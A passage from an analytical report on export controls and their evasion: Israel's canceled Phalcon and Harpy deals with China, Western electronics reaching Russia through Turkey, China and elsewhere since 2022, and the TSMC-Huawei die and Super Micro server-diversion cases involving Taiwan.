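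The United States had no legal power to stop the sale, so it used its aid to Israel as leverage. Representative Sonny Callahan, who chaired the House subcommittee on foreign aid, proposed withholding $250 million from Israel until it canceled the sale. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* records that the subcommittee rejected his proposal by nine votes to six on 20 June 2000, but the House committee promised to return to the issue.

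Prime Minister Ehud Barak also needed American support in his negotiations with the Palestinians. In April he had let the visiting Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, believe that the sale would go through, but he canceled it on 12 July, during the Camp David summit. Kumaraswamy writes that the decision came hours before Congress was to vote on suspending aid.

Israel did not send China a formal letter of cancellation for another year. Barak's successor, Ariel Sharon, apparently hoped that the new Bush administration would let the sale proceed. In March 2002 Israel agreed to pay China $350 million, $160 million more than China had paid in advance, according to the newspaper *Ha'aretz*. An earlier report had put the compensation at only $75 million. The Forward's *China Crisis Straining U.S.-Israel Ties* reports that Israel sold the system to India instead in 2003. Kumaraswamy suggests that Washington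 may have approved the Indian sale to make up for the loss.

### The Harpy

The Harpy is a drone that searches for radar signals and destroys the transmitter by crashing into it. Shichor writes in *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (2005) that the Harpy contained no American technology and that Israel had reported the sale to Washington, which was unhappy but did not explicitly object. By 1999 Israel had reportedly sold China about a hundred Harpy drones for $55 million to $70 million, a small sum compared with the Phalcon deal.

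The trouble began when China sent some of the equipment back to Israel. In 2003 China asked Israel to renew its stock of spare parts, and Israel agreed and told Washington. Harpy components probably reached Israel in August 2004. By December American officials believed Israel was upgrading them, possibly with sensors that could find a radar even after its crew switched it off.

Israel said that it was servicing the drones under the original contract, which predated the promises it made after the Phalcon affair to consult Washington. The Americans considered the work a new deal that Israel should have reported. They also pointed to an assurance from January 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Arms Exports to China of Growing Concern to U.S.* (2003) reported that Israel had told them it would export nothing that could harm American security. The Americans demanded that Israel stop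 the work and keep the components, although these belonged to China. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because replacing an old sensor with a newer one could count as either maintenance or an upgrade.

In December 2004 Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official and one of Israel's strongest supporters in the administration, reportedly demanded the resignation of Amos Yaron, the director general of Israel's Defense Ministry. According to The Forward's *U.S. Suspends Cooperation With Israel on Fighter Jet*, Feith complained that Yaron had hidden the implications of the Harpy deal from him. The Pentagon then refused to deal with Yaron.

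Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Condoleezza Rice reportedly approved sanctions on Israel that became public in June 2005. The United States suspended cooperation with the Israeli Air Force on the Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35. It also suspended other joint projects and froze deliveries of night-vision equipment, according to the Mail & Guardian's *US acts over Israeli arms sales to China* (2005). Pentagon spokesmen told AFP (2005) that the restrictions were case by case and mostly concerned the fighter, and that there was no general freeze. The restrictions put pressure directly on a government, whereas Congress had aimed its sanctions over the Soviet propeller mills at two companies, Toshiba and Kongsberg.

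The Pentagon also demanded details of sixty Israeli deals with China and a review of Israel's export controls. Defense Minister Shaul Mofaz told the heads of about fifty arms companies that they needed written permission to negotiate with Chinese customers or to visit China. Israel canceled the Harpy work and again had to negotiate compensation with China.

### Israel's objections

Israeli officials argued that they did not need another country's license to export Israeli technology, and legally they were probably right about the Phalcon and the Harpy. But Israel was receiving $2.2 billion a year in American military grants, and it wanted the new fighter. Kumaraswamy adds that much of Israel's arms industry had benefited from American technology and assistance, which makes it harder to say that any of its products were developed without American help.

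Some Israelis also accused Washington of protecting its own arms companies. The accusation is not very convincing for China, since the United States had stopped its firms from selling arms there after 1989. Israeli officials had a better example in India. The Arms Control Association reported in 2005 that the United States had blocked Israel from selling India its Arrow missile defense system while considering a sale of the American Patriot. But the United States had paid almost half the annual cost of developing the Arrow, which gave it grounds for a say in the sale whatever its commercial motives. It also let India buy the Phalcon, which suggests that its objection to the earlier Phalcon deal was mainly about China.

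Israel also lost a means of influencing Chinese arms sales in the Middle East, and had nothing comparable after 2005. Evron writes that in the 1980s Israel had persuaded China to stop sending ballistic missiles to Arab countries and had stopped selling arms to Taiwan in return. Israel's influence was limited even then, since China sold intermediate-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in the same decade.

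### The 2005 understanding and the new law

On 16 August 2005 the U.S. and Israeli defense ministries announced an understanding meant to "remedy problems of the past" but kept its text secret. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* (2005), Israel agreed to consult the United States about sales to sensitive countries, to pass new legislation and to follow parts of the Wassenaar Arrangement without joining it. Pentagon officials said that Israel had offered to start with controls on dual-use sensors and lasers. The United States would restore joint projects in stages as Israel kept its promises. Yaron retired in September, but in late October Israel was still shut out of the fighter program.

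Both governments denied that the United States had gained a veto. Daniel Ayalon, the Israeli ambassador, called "mutual consultation" the main principle (United Nations, *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales*, 2005). Evron, who relies on Israeli press reports, writes that Washington had demanded a right of approval over all defense and dual-use exports to China, and that Israeli exporters later lost deals while waiting for American decisions. In 2007 a former American official, quoted in "U.S. OKs Israel-China Spy Sat Deal," spoke of "our de facto veto right over their exports," which he said the United States, out of courtesy, did not acknowledge.

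The Congressional Research Service also mentions two later deals that Israel dropped under American pressure, an upgrade of Venezuela's F-16 fighters in 2006 and a bid to help sell Swedish fighters to India in 2009. These deals are weaker evidence of an American veto over Israeli technology because both involved American equipment or components.

In 2006 Israel also moved licensing from SIBAT to a new Defense Export Control Directorate, so the officials who promoted arms sales no longer approved them. The Defense Export Control Law of 2007 required licenses for more activities and added severe penalties for exports to buyers under a UN ban. The reforms also brought Wassenaar's dual-use list into Israeli law and gave the foreign and industry ministries a formal part in licensing. The Defense Ministry kept the leading role because the new directorate belongs to it.

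Critics in Israel soon complained that the Defense Ministry had become stricter than Washington. Evron cites the 2008 Beijing Olympics, where the ministry's ban on exporting homeland-security equipment to China kept Israeli firms out while Western companies took part. Shichor had reported in 2005 that the United States itself blocked Israeli firms from the Olympic security tenders. Many Israeli technology companies also chose to avoid China for fear of losing American customers.

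Civilian trade nevertheless grew from less than $1 billion in 2000 to more than $8 billion in 2012. Evron warned that joint research, Chinese investment and electronics sales within this trade could also transfer militarily useful technology, and were much harder to supervise than arms contracts. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, for example, was developing products in Israel through Toga Networks, a privately owned Israeli firm with no other known client.

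## Western electronics reaching Russia through Turkey and Europe since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and ten other governments barred their firms from selling Russia advanced electronics, industrial equipment and other goods useful for the war. Taiwan and Singapore joined them, but Turkey, a member of both NATO and the Wassenaar Arrangement, did not. The United States had objected to arms sales that Israel's government licensed, but its complaint about Turkey was mainly that traders there were forwarding other countries' goods to Russia, a trade Turkey had not banned.

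### The shared list of high-priority items

The bans are broad. CEPII, a French center for research on the world economy, counted restrictions on 2,067 of 4,646 products exported to Russia (2025). In June 2024, BIS added 522 product codes to the American controls in a single rule.

Some of these goods matter far more to the Russian army than others. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, documented large numbers of foreign-made parts, especially electronics, in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine, according to Ito's *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (2026). BIS worked with the EU, Japan and Britain on a common list of the items Russia most wanted for its weapons. The list began with 38 items in July 2023 and grew to 45 that September, when BIS added items including bearings for heavy vehicles. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) has 50.

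Integrated circuits are in the top tier of the list, because Russia does not make the ones its precision weapons need and few other countries do. Below them are parts for wireless communication and satellite navigation, then other electronic components, cameras, bearings and optics. The lowest tier covers equipment for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools of the kind Toshiba Machine once sold to Leningrad. According to Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High Priority Items* (2023), a law firm's summary, anyone sending a listed item to Russia needs an American license, even to re-export it from another country.

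Each item on the list is a six-digit customs code used worldwide to classify goods, so researchers can follow the trade in public statistics. But each code covers a whole product category. One includes ordinary network equipment, so a rise in trade under it could come from shipments of missile parts or office routers.

### Working around Wassenaar

The coalition could not have built this system inside the Wassenaar Arrangement because Russia is a member and can block any addition to the shared lists. Russia has allowed some changes, but it would hardly approve controls aimed at itself.

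The other members have therefore written controls into their own laws and coordinated them outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The high-priority list needed agreement among four authorities rather than forty-two. The extra commitments by EU states in the September 2026 list update served the same purpose.

The weakness of export controls is that they bind only the governments that adopt them. Turkey belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but membership did not oblige it to refuse Russian customers.

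### How the trade moved

The coalition's direct exports fell quickly. Ito compared EU exports of banned goods to Russia with exports of other goods and exports to other countries, before and after the invasion. He estimated that EU exports of banned goods to Russia were about 73 percent lower than they would otherwise have been (a change of −1.307 in the logarithm of exports). For high-priority goods, the fall was 93 percent.

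Total EU exports to Russia fell to 37 percent of their prewar level, according to the ifo Institute's *EU Exports to Russia Down to 37 Percent of Prewar Level* (2024). One reason they did not fall further is that the sanctions then covered only 32 percent of EU products, including champagne but not prosecco.

Russian buyers seem to have prepared in advance. In 2021 they bought about $20 million a month of the highest-priority chips from the Netherlands, but in December they bought $63 million, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026). The Kyiv School of Economics' institute publishes the tracker quarterly.

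Ito found that banned goods from China, India, Turkey and the countries around the Caspian Sea replaced about half of the EU's lost exports to Russia in 2022 and almost all in 2023. Exports from the Caspian countries, including Kazakhstan, were 63 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (2024), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, named mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as the main routes for battlefield goods. It also found very large increases in Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

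The ifo Institute's *Russia Circumventing Sanctions via CIS Countries and Turkey* (2024) reported that in 2022 Armenia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkey exported 50 times as much of certain critical goods to Russia as a 2019 baseline. That baseline was the same countries' exports of general goods to all destinations, which makes the multiple hard to interpret. It is better evidence that exports to Russia were unusually high than of how high they were.

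### What customs records can prove

Customs statistics record what crossed a border and where the exporter said it was going. They cannot show that a circuit sold in Russia is the same one that left Germany for Kazakhstan a month earlier. A Kazakh or Turkish firm may instead have sold Russia its own products or goods from China.

In this report, "diversion" means controlled goods going to a forbidden user. Economists use "trade diversion" to mean a buyer switching to a new supplier, as CEPII explains. Russia could replace a German power converter with a Chinese one without anyone breaking a coalition rule, though the ban would lose some of its effect.

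Ito tried to separate re-exports from sales by new suppliers. He tested whether countries that bought more of a product from the EU also sold more of it to Russia, found only limited evidence that they did, and concluded that new suppliers had weakened the bans more than re-exports had. In *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner found that countries friendly to Russia became 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods there.

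Another test compares two countries' records of the same shipment. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) found goods that were recorded as exports to Russia's neighbors through Russia but never appeared in the neighbors' import records. This is closer to proof of diversion, because the goods probably stayed in Russia. The paper also found signs that exporters were declaring banned products as similar legal ones.

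Russia has published no detailed trade figures since 2022, so the Kyiv researchers have to add up what its trading partners report. The United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level figures, though an earlier study by their institute found that about 5 percent of Russia's high-priority imports came from there in 2023. Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024.

These gaps affect the most important number, how far Russia's imports of these goods have fallen. According to the Kyiv tracker, Russia's high-priority imports have been less than half their prewar value for an extended period. The Bruegel paper had found that battlefield imports surged from mid-2022 and came close to prewar levels. Timing or the choice of goods could explain part of the difference. But Risinger and colleagues compared trading partners' figures with Russian transaction records and found considerable underreporting,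 apparently by China and Hong Kong in particular. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than the partners' totals suggest.

### Turkey

Turkey was a minor supplier before the war. Its exports of high-priority goods to Russia and five former Soviet countries suspected of passing them on averaged $28 million in 2015–21, according to *FT* (2023), The Kyiv Independent's summary of *Financial Times* reporting. They reached $158 million in the first nine months of 2023, three times as much as in the same period of 2022. *Turkey Hikes Exports of Military-Goods Exported to Russia*, published by Trade Data Monitor, which supplied the data, quotes the *Financial Times*'s description of Turkey as a possible conduit for goods from the allies' own manufacturers.

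Turkey's imports of high-priority goods from the G7 countries had also risen by more than 60 percent, to nearly $500 million, according to Euronews' *Turkey faces scrutiny as exports to Russia surge* (2023). Turkey reported exports to intermediary countries that did not record a matching rise in imports, which suggests that some goods went elsewhere, probably to Russia. But even if all $158 million of the exports had come from the G7, more than two-thirds of Turkey's purchases from the G7 would have stayed in the country or gone to other customers.

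Re: Russia (2024), an analysis website, puts Russian imports of military goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023. Turkey's recorded exports were about 2 percent of that. The real share may have been higher, since goods in transit through Turkey may not be recorded as Turkish exports.

Turkish intermediaries were motivated by profit, according to *A game of cat and mouse* (2025), a report from Warsaw's Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW). Economists found that prices of sanctioned goods sold from Turkey to Russian importers rose by 25 to 55 percent compared with other exports, as summarized in Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

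Turkey first tightened the rules without announcing it. About a year into the war, Russian logistics firms found that Turkish customs had stopped processing transit goods of non-Turkish origin. The Moscow Times' *Sanctions Loophole Closed as Turkey Blocks Parallel Imports to Russia* quotes a manager at one of the firms who expected no official order, because issuing one would mean admitting Turkey's part in the earlier shipments. Exports kept rising that year, so the measure cannot have closed the route.

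The United States targeted the companies supplying Russia and the banks that handled their payments. In December 2023 President Biden authorized sanctions on foreign banks that served Russia's arms industry. Early in 2024 BIS blacklisted 30 entities outside Russia for supplying it, including 16 in Turkey, twice as many as in China, according to BakerHostetler's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2024). That August a senior American official went to Turkey to warn of "consequences" if the trade continued.

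A few weeks later, Turkey changed its electronic customs system to block exports to Russia of more than four dozen categories of American-origin goods. *Turkey blocks exports of military-linked goods to Russia after US warning* (Samson, Seddon and Cook, 2024) cites three people with direct knowledge of the change. Ankara made no announcement because the issue was politically sensitive, according to an October 2024 article in The Moscow Times. As described, the block applied to American goods, so European or Japanese components could still have passed unless another rule stopped them.

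Carnegie Endowment (2025) also credits Turkey with stopping sanctioned EU goods and blocking Mir, the Russian payment system, and says Turkish banks halted transactions with Russian banks. It attributes Turkey's growing compliance to its need for American help on other issues, above all the Kurds in Syria.

India is a useful comparison because its monthly figures are available. Its sales to Russia of one group of electronics and navigation equipment rose from at most about $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. A US Treasury official had reportedly written to India's banks in July, and by September sales had fallen to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues see the fall as a sign that the threat to banks was powerful, but say Russia and India may also have been rebalancing their trade.

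No equally clear series exists for Turkey. The Kyiv researchers do not try to estimate its re-exports because the coalition legally sells Turkey so much that they cannot separate out what goes on to Russia. Economists at the ifo Institute have estimated the whole flow of rerouted EU goods. According to Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues in *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods*, the bans of 2022 and 2023 had gaps and in effect added only 19 percent to the cost of trading. Stronger enforcement and pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024 then cut exports to 8 percent of the prewar level.

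*European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey* (De La Feld, 2026) reports a similar ifo figure of 6 percent for indirect exports, down from between 13 and 24 percent before the tightening. Turkey accounted for 36 percent of the goods, China for 23 percent, Hong Kong for 16 percent and the United Arab Emirates for 10 percent. These are probably shares of the goods that reached Russia indirectly. The article describes them as shares of the European equipment in the Russian army's hands, but trade data cannot show whether a part ended up in a weapon. If the 36 percent applies to the period since the tightening, the flow through Turkey is about 2 percent of what the EU used to sell Russia.

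Ito's results do not fit easily with Turkey's first place. He found that Turkey sold Russia more banned goods after 2022, but he did not find that the EU sold Turkey unusually large amounts of them. A small re-export trade could be indistinguishable from normal EU sales to Turkey, and a short surge would not show up in his yearly figures. Some of the goods Turkey sold may also have come from its own factories or from outside the EU.

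European governments still treat Turkey as a serious problem for sanctions enforcement. On 15 October 2026 the EU announced sanctions on two trading firms based in Turkey, Begler Tekstil and Medse Group, which it said were part of decentralized schemes to evade sanctions (The Brussels Times' *EU cracks down on oil sanctions evasion* (2026)). Two days earlier, EU and Turkish ministers had discussed sanctions at a meeting about EU-Turkey trade, which was worth €217.6 billion in 2025 (The Brussels Times' *EU-Turkey trade talks spotlight customs reforms, pressure on sanctions compliance* (2026)).

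On 26 November Nikos Christodoulides, the president of Cyprus, called Turkey "the champion of the violation of sanctions against Russia." He cited a report by the EU's sanctions envoy, but Powers could not confirm which report he meant or what it contained (*Cyprus takes aim at Turkey's role in helping Russia evade sanctions*, 2026). Christodoulides is not a neutral source, since Turkey has occupied northern Cyprus for decades. His claim is plausible for rerouted EU goods but wrong for Russia's high-priority imports as a whole, because most of those come from China.

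So far the EU has reserved its strongest measures for smaller economies. In February 2026 the European Commission proposed using the EU's power to ban exports of particular goods to countries suspected of re-exporting them. In November, draft documents named Kyrgyzstan as the first target of a countrywide measure, for helping to evade financial restrictions. Similar measures against Turkey, the EU's fifth-largest trading partner, would cost European exporters much more.

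### Weak enforcement inside the EU

Some of the leakage begins before goods leave Europe. The EU had adopted 21 packages of sanctions by August 2026. Its governments approve them unanimously, and each country's customs service and courts enforce them, much as CoCom's members did. The European Court of Auditors concluded in *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) that the sanctions had largely stopped direct exports of the goods Russia's military needs most. But it warned of "forum-shopping," in which a company sends its goods through whichever member state applies the rules least strictly.

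The auditors blamed ambiguous laws as well as differences in staffing and practice. According to The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* (2026), they also found that some member states used the systems for sharing information more than others. A customs officer in one country may therefore not know that another country has already refused a shipment.

According to the Kyiv tracker, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Finland and Sweden had depended more than most countries on selling these goods to Russia. They were generally slower to cut ties and more likely to redirect sales to Russia's partners in the Eurasian customs union, including Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. Some of the redirected sales were too small to point clearly to re-export.

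Network equipment is the most suspicious example. Sweden, Latvia and the United States accounted for most of a rise in sales to the customs union, while sales from the Netherlands, Russia's main prewar supplier, did not rise in the same way. But the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found little evidence that coalition exporters had rerouted high-priority goods through the customs union on a large scale.

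Lefebvre (2026), in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*, found that the direct cost to French exporters was small overall but fell heavily on a few industries and firms. Some exporters therefore had more reason than others to look for a way around the bans.

Many of the Western parts in Russian weapons never passed through the EU. A January 2024 study by the Kyiv institute, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement*, found that almost all the foreign components on the battlefield came from companies based in coalition countries. Most were made outside those countries and reached Russia through distributors in places such as China, Hong Kong and Turkey. The institute blamed manufacturers for not checking their distributors. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Private Sector Compliance*, a June 2026 training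 presentation, advises companies to watch their branches in those three places, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan, which is itself a member of the coalition.

### China, Hong Kong and the machine tools

China has been a much larger source than any ally. It supplied 25 to 30 percent of Russia's high-priority imports before the war and 75 to 85 percent as of late 2025, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock.

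Goods shipped from China to Russia may include Western products. Re: Russia reports that Chinese companies made 41 percent of the military goods Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023, while American companies made 25.5 percent, Taiwanese companies 7 percent and EU companies 6.1 percent. By then, China's share of high-priority goods shipped to Russia was approaching three-quarters. The shares made in Chinese companies' names and shipped from China come from different data, but the gap between them suggests that a good part of what China shipped was foreign-branded.

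Hong Kong replaced the Netherlands as Russia's main source of the most sensitive chips, though at a much lower volume. Risinger and Hilgenstock think the processors and other circuits from there may still be mostly coalition-made. A Ukrainian presidential adviser said that at least €47 million of sanctioned goods had passed through Hong Kong between January 2024 and February 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine urges EU to stop re-export schemes*.

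The bans have raised the prices Russia pays. In 2025 it paid China about four times the price that China's other customers paid for high-priority goods. The estimate depends on how researchers treat extreme values and mixed units, and Russia already paid a markup before the war, perhaps because its buyers chose better models. Higher prices can also hide a fall in supply when imports are measured by value. Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings rose by 76 percent in value between 2021 and 2024, but their volume fell by 13 percent, so the average price roughly doubled.

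Machine tools are the only category in which Russia's imports have grown since the controls began. Before the war, Russia bought most of its computer-controlled machines from coalition countries, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. When its arms factories expanded in 2022 and 2023, it turned to Chinese suppliers and soon paid them a markup of nearly 300 percent. Because of the markup, the number of machines probably grew less than the spending.

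The trade figures do not identify who built each machine, so some of the machines arriving from China may be foreign models. In the 1980s the Soviet Union needed Toshiba Machine and Forest Line because only a few Western and Japanese firms could build the mills it wanted. Russia now has a large supplier outside the coalition in China, and even perfect enforcement by Turkey and the EU would not cut off that supply.

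## Taiwan: Huawei's chip dies and Super Micro's servers

China can supply Russia with machine tools, but it cannot yet make enough advanced AI chips for itself. Taiwan makes most of the world's supply, and since 2022 the United States has required a license to sell the best ones to China. Taiwan is not in the Wassenaar Arrangement and has no defense treaty with Washington, but it counts as an ally because the United States supplies most of its weapons.

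Chips made or handled in Taiwan have reached China in at least two ways. A Taiwanese factory unknowingly made parts for China's Huawei, and dealers bought finished servers for users who did not exist.

### What a foundry can see

Chipmakers print many copies of a circuit on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. They cut the wafer into small rectangles called dies, each carrying one copy, and seal the dies into packages that fit on a circuit board. A large processor may contain several dies.

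Most companies that design chips do not own factories. They send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other firms. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A foundry receives the full layout of the circuit, but the layout does not show who will use the chip, so the foundry depends largely on what the customer tells it. TSMC warned investors in its annual report for 2024 that its position in the supply chain limited what it could learn about the final users of its products.

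In 2020 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei could no longer order from TSMC openly, but an order from a different company would not have drawn the same scrutiny.

### The die in Huawei's processor

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. Reuters then reported that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, because a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor.

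If this is right, Sophgo ordered the dies in its own name and Huawei got them. The reports did not explain how the dies passed from Sophgo to Huawei, or whether Huawei had supplied the design.

Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, direct or indirect, and said it had sent TSMC a report to prove it. Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect. TSMC said it had obeyed the law and was cooperating with the authorities. TSMC had made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei before the ban, so Huawei could have been using old stock, but that would not explain why a chip made for Sophgo matched Huawei's.

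The Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told it Huawei had more than two million of the dies. A month later, Lennart Heim of RAND told Reuters that TSMC had made almost three million chips matching the design. Neither figure comes from TSMC's published records, but together they suggest a very large order. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two such dies, so two million would be enough for a million processors if none were lost in packaging. Huawei's main alternative was the Chinese foundry SMIC, which had trouble making comparable dies in quantity.

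In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips used for AI. In January 2025, it put Sophgo on its Entity List, which names companies that need a license to receive American technology. That April, two people told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. The regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions.

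TSMC could be liable even if Sophgo deceived it. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made an AI chip for any company based in China, whoever the final user was. Unlike Toshiba Machine, TSMC apparently did not know the real customer, but it had the chip's complete design. The department had announced no charge against TSMC when Reuters published its report, and the investigation's current status is unclear.

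### The foundry due-diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that relies less on customers' own statements. Foundries must now presume that any logic chip made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process is a controlled AI chip intended for data centers. The numbers are industry names for generations of manufacturing technology, and lower numbers mean denser circuits. A foundry needs a license to supply a Chinese customer unless it can overcome the presumption.

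The rule originally gave it three main ways to do so:

- BIS had approved the chip's designer, or the designer came from Taiwan or another friendly country and met certain conditions.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China, and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS confirmed the transistor count.

The transistor limit is useful because a foundry can estimate a die's transistor count from its size and the density of the foundry's own process, without asking the customer. The packaging conditions matter because a buyer can order smaller dies and join several later, as Huawei does with the Ascend 910C.

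On 19 November 2026 BIS tightened the rule as a small part of a broader rule on AI chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says that foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when BIS has neither approved nor authorized the designer. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based.

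Checking ownership makes it harder for a Chinese company to order through a foreign subsidiary, but it would not by itself expose an independent firm ordering on that company's behalf. Sophgo said it was independent of Huawei, although being based in China would probably be enough to restrict its orders today.

### The American case against three Super Micro associates

The second route involved finished servers. Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company, builds servers that use Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men associated with the company: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

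According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers, supposedly for its own use. The department calls it "Company-1" and does not name its country. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, from which they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for delivery to China. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), based on the indictment, identifies the chips as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200.

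In this account, the servers passed through Taiwan while still in their manufacturer's possession, and their paperwork correctly listed Company-1 as the next stop. The alleged diversion began after they reached Southeast Asia, so Taiwanese customs officers had little reason to stop them.

Most reports of the case repeat the figure of $2.5 billion, which is the approximate value of everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They do not say in the press release that every server in the larger total went there.

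An FBI official quoted in the same release mentioned "hundreds of servers," which seems low. The $510 million would buy a thousand at roughly half a million dollars each, about the American price of a newer model.

### How the inspections allegedly failed

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed Company-1's growing orders, put some shipments on hold and began audits. According to Nonpro Archive, the indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for the servers it was buying.

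For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with nonworking replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Super Micro's team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December, and that surveillance cameras filmed them changing the labels. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer.

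Counting boxes and reading serial numbers could not expose this kind of fraud, but switching on a few machines would have. Even an accurate count shows only where the servers were on the day it was done.

### The pleas and the company's defense

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts, covering conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the three announced in March. Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is due in September 2027. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November, so one of the dates may refer to a later filing.

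Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported, and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors say that Steven Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, which makes suspects there hard to recover, as they were in West Germany in Richard Müller's time. Sun has pleaded guilty, but the allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

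Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. The company said it had put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, then wrote to stakeholders that Super Micro appeared to be a victim of schemes that "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team" (Supermicro, 2026).

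The prosecutors' account supports him on the compliance team, since the dummies were allegedly meant to fool it. The company as a whole is harder to treat as an outsider to the scheme, because one of the accused sat on its board and Super Micro received the money for the servers. The independent directors' investigation found that current senior executives had not taken part in the wrongdoing, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026).

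### The charges in Keelung

Taiwan's own case became public on 21 May 2026, when prosecutors in Keelung said they were investigating three people for smuggling Super Micro servers with forged documents. The Taipei Times article *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) called it Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling. On 29 June investigators searched Super Micro's Taiwan headquarters, its distributor Albatron and the data-center company Chief Telecom. Prosecutors indicted nine people on 24 August, including one manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two at Super Micro's.

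According to the prosecutors' statement reported in Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), these people got around safeguards on the sale of Nvidia's most advanced servers. Buyers had to be on a list of approved customers, document who would use the machines and promise not to resell them. For more than eight servers, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro also had to inspect the site.

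Prosecutors have not disclosed how Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese dealer, got onto the list. It ordered 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip, supposedly for a Chief Telecom data center that lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run them. The Nvidia manager, also surnamed Chang but not the Steven Chang of the American case, allegedly told Nvidia that the required check was complete. According to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026), he and one of the Super Micro employees took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the site without telling them that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space.

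The three deals covered two, 64 and 64 servers. All 66 from the first two reached China, 50 through Indonesia and 16 directly. From the third, eight went to Japan, then to Hong Kong and on to buyers in China. Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan that helped move these eight, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The other 56 were also bound for a company in Japan, but Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped them (Taipei Times, 2026).

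Public accounts of the seizure differ slightly. In July, The Next Web's *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe* (2026) reported that the coast guard intercepted 50 servers with Nvidia's GB300 on 20 May. The August charges mention only servers with the B300, a different Nvidia product.

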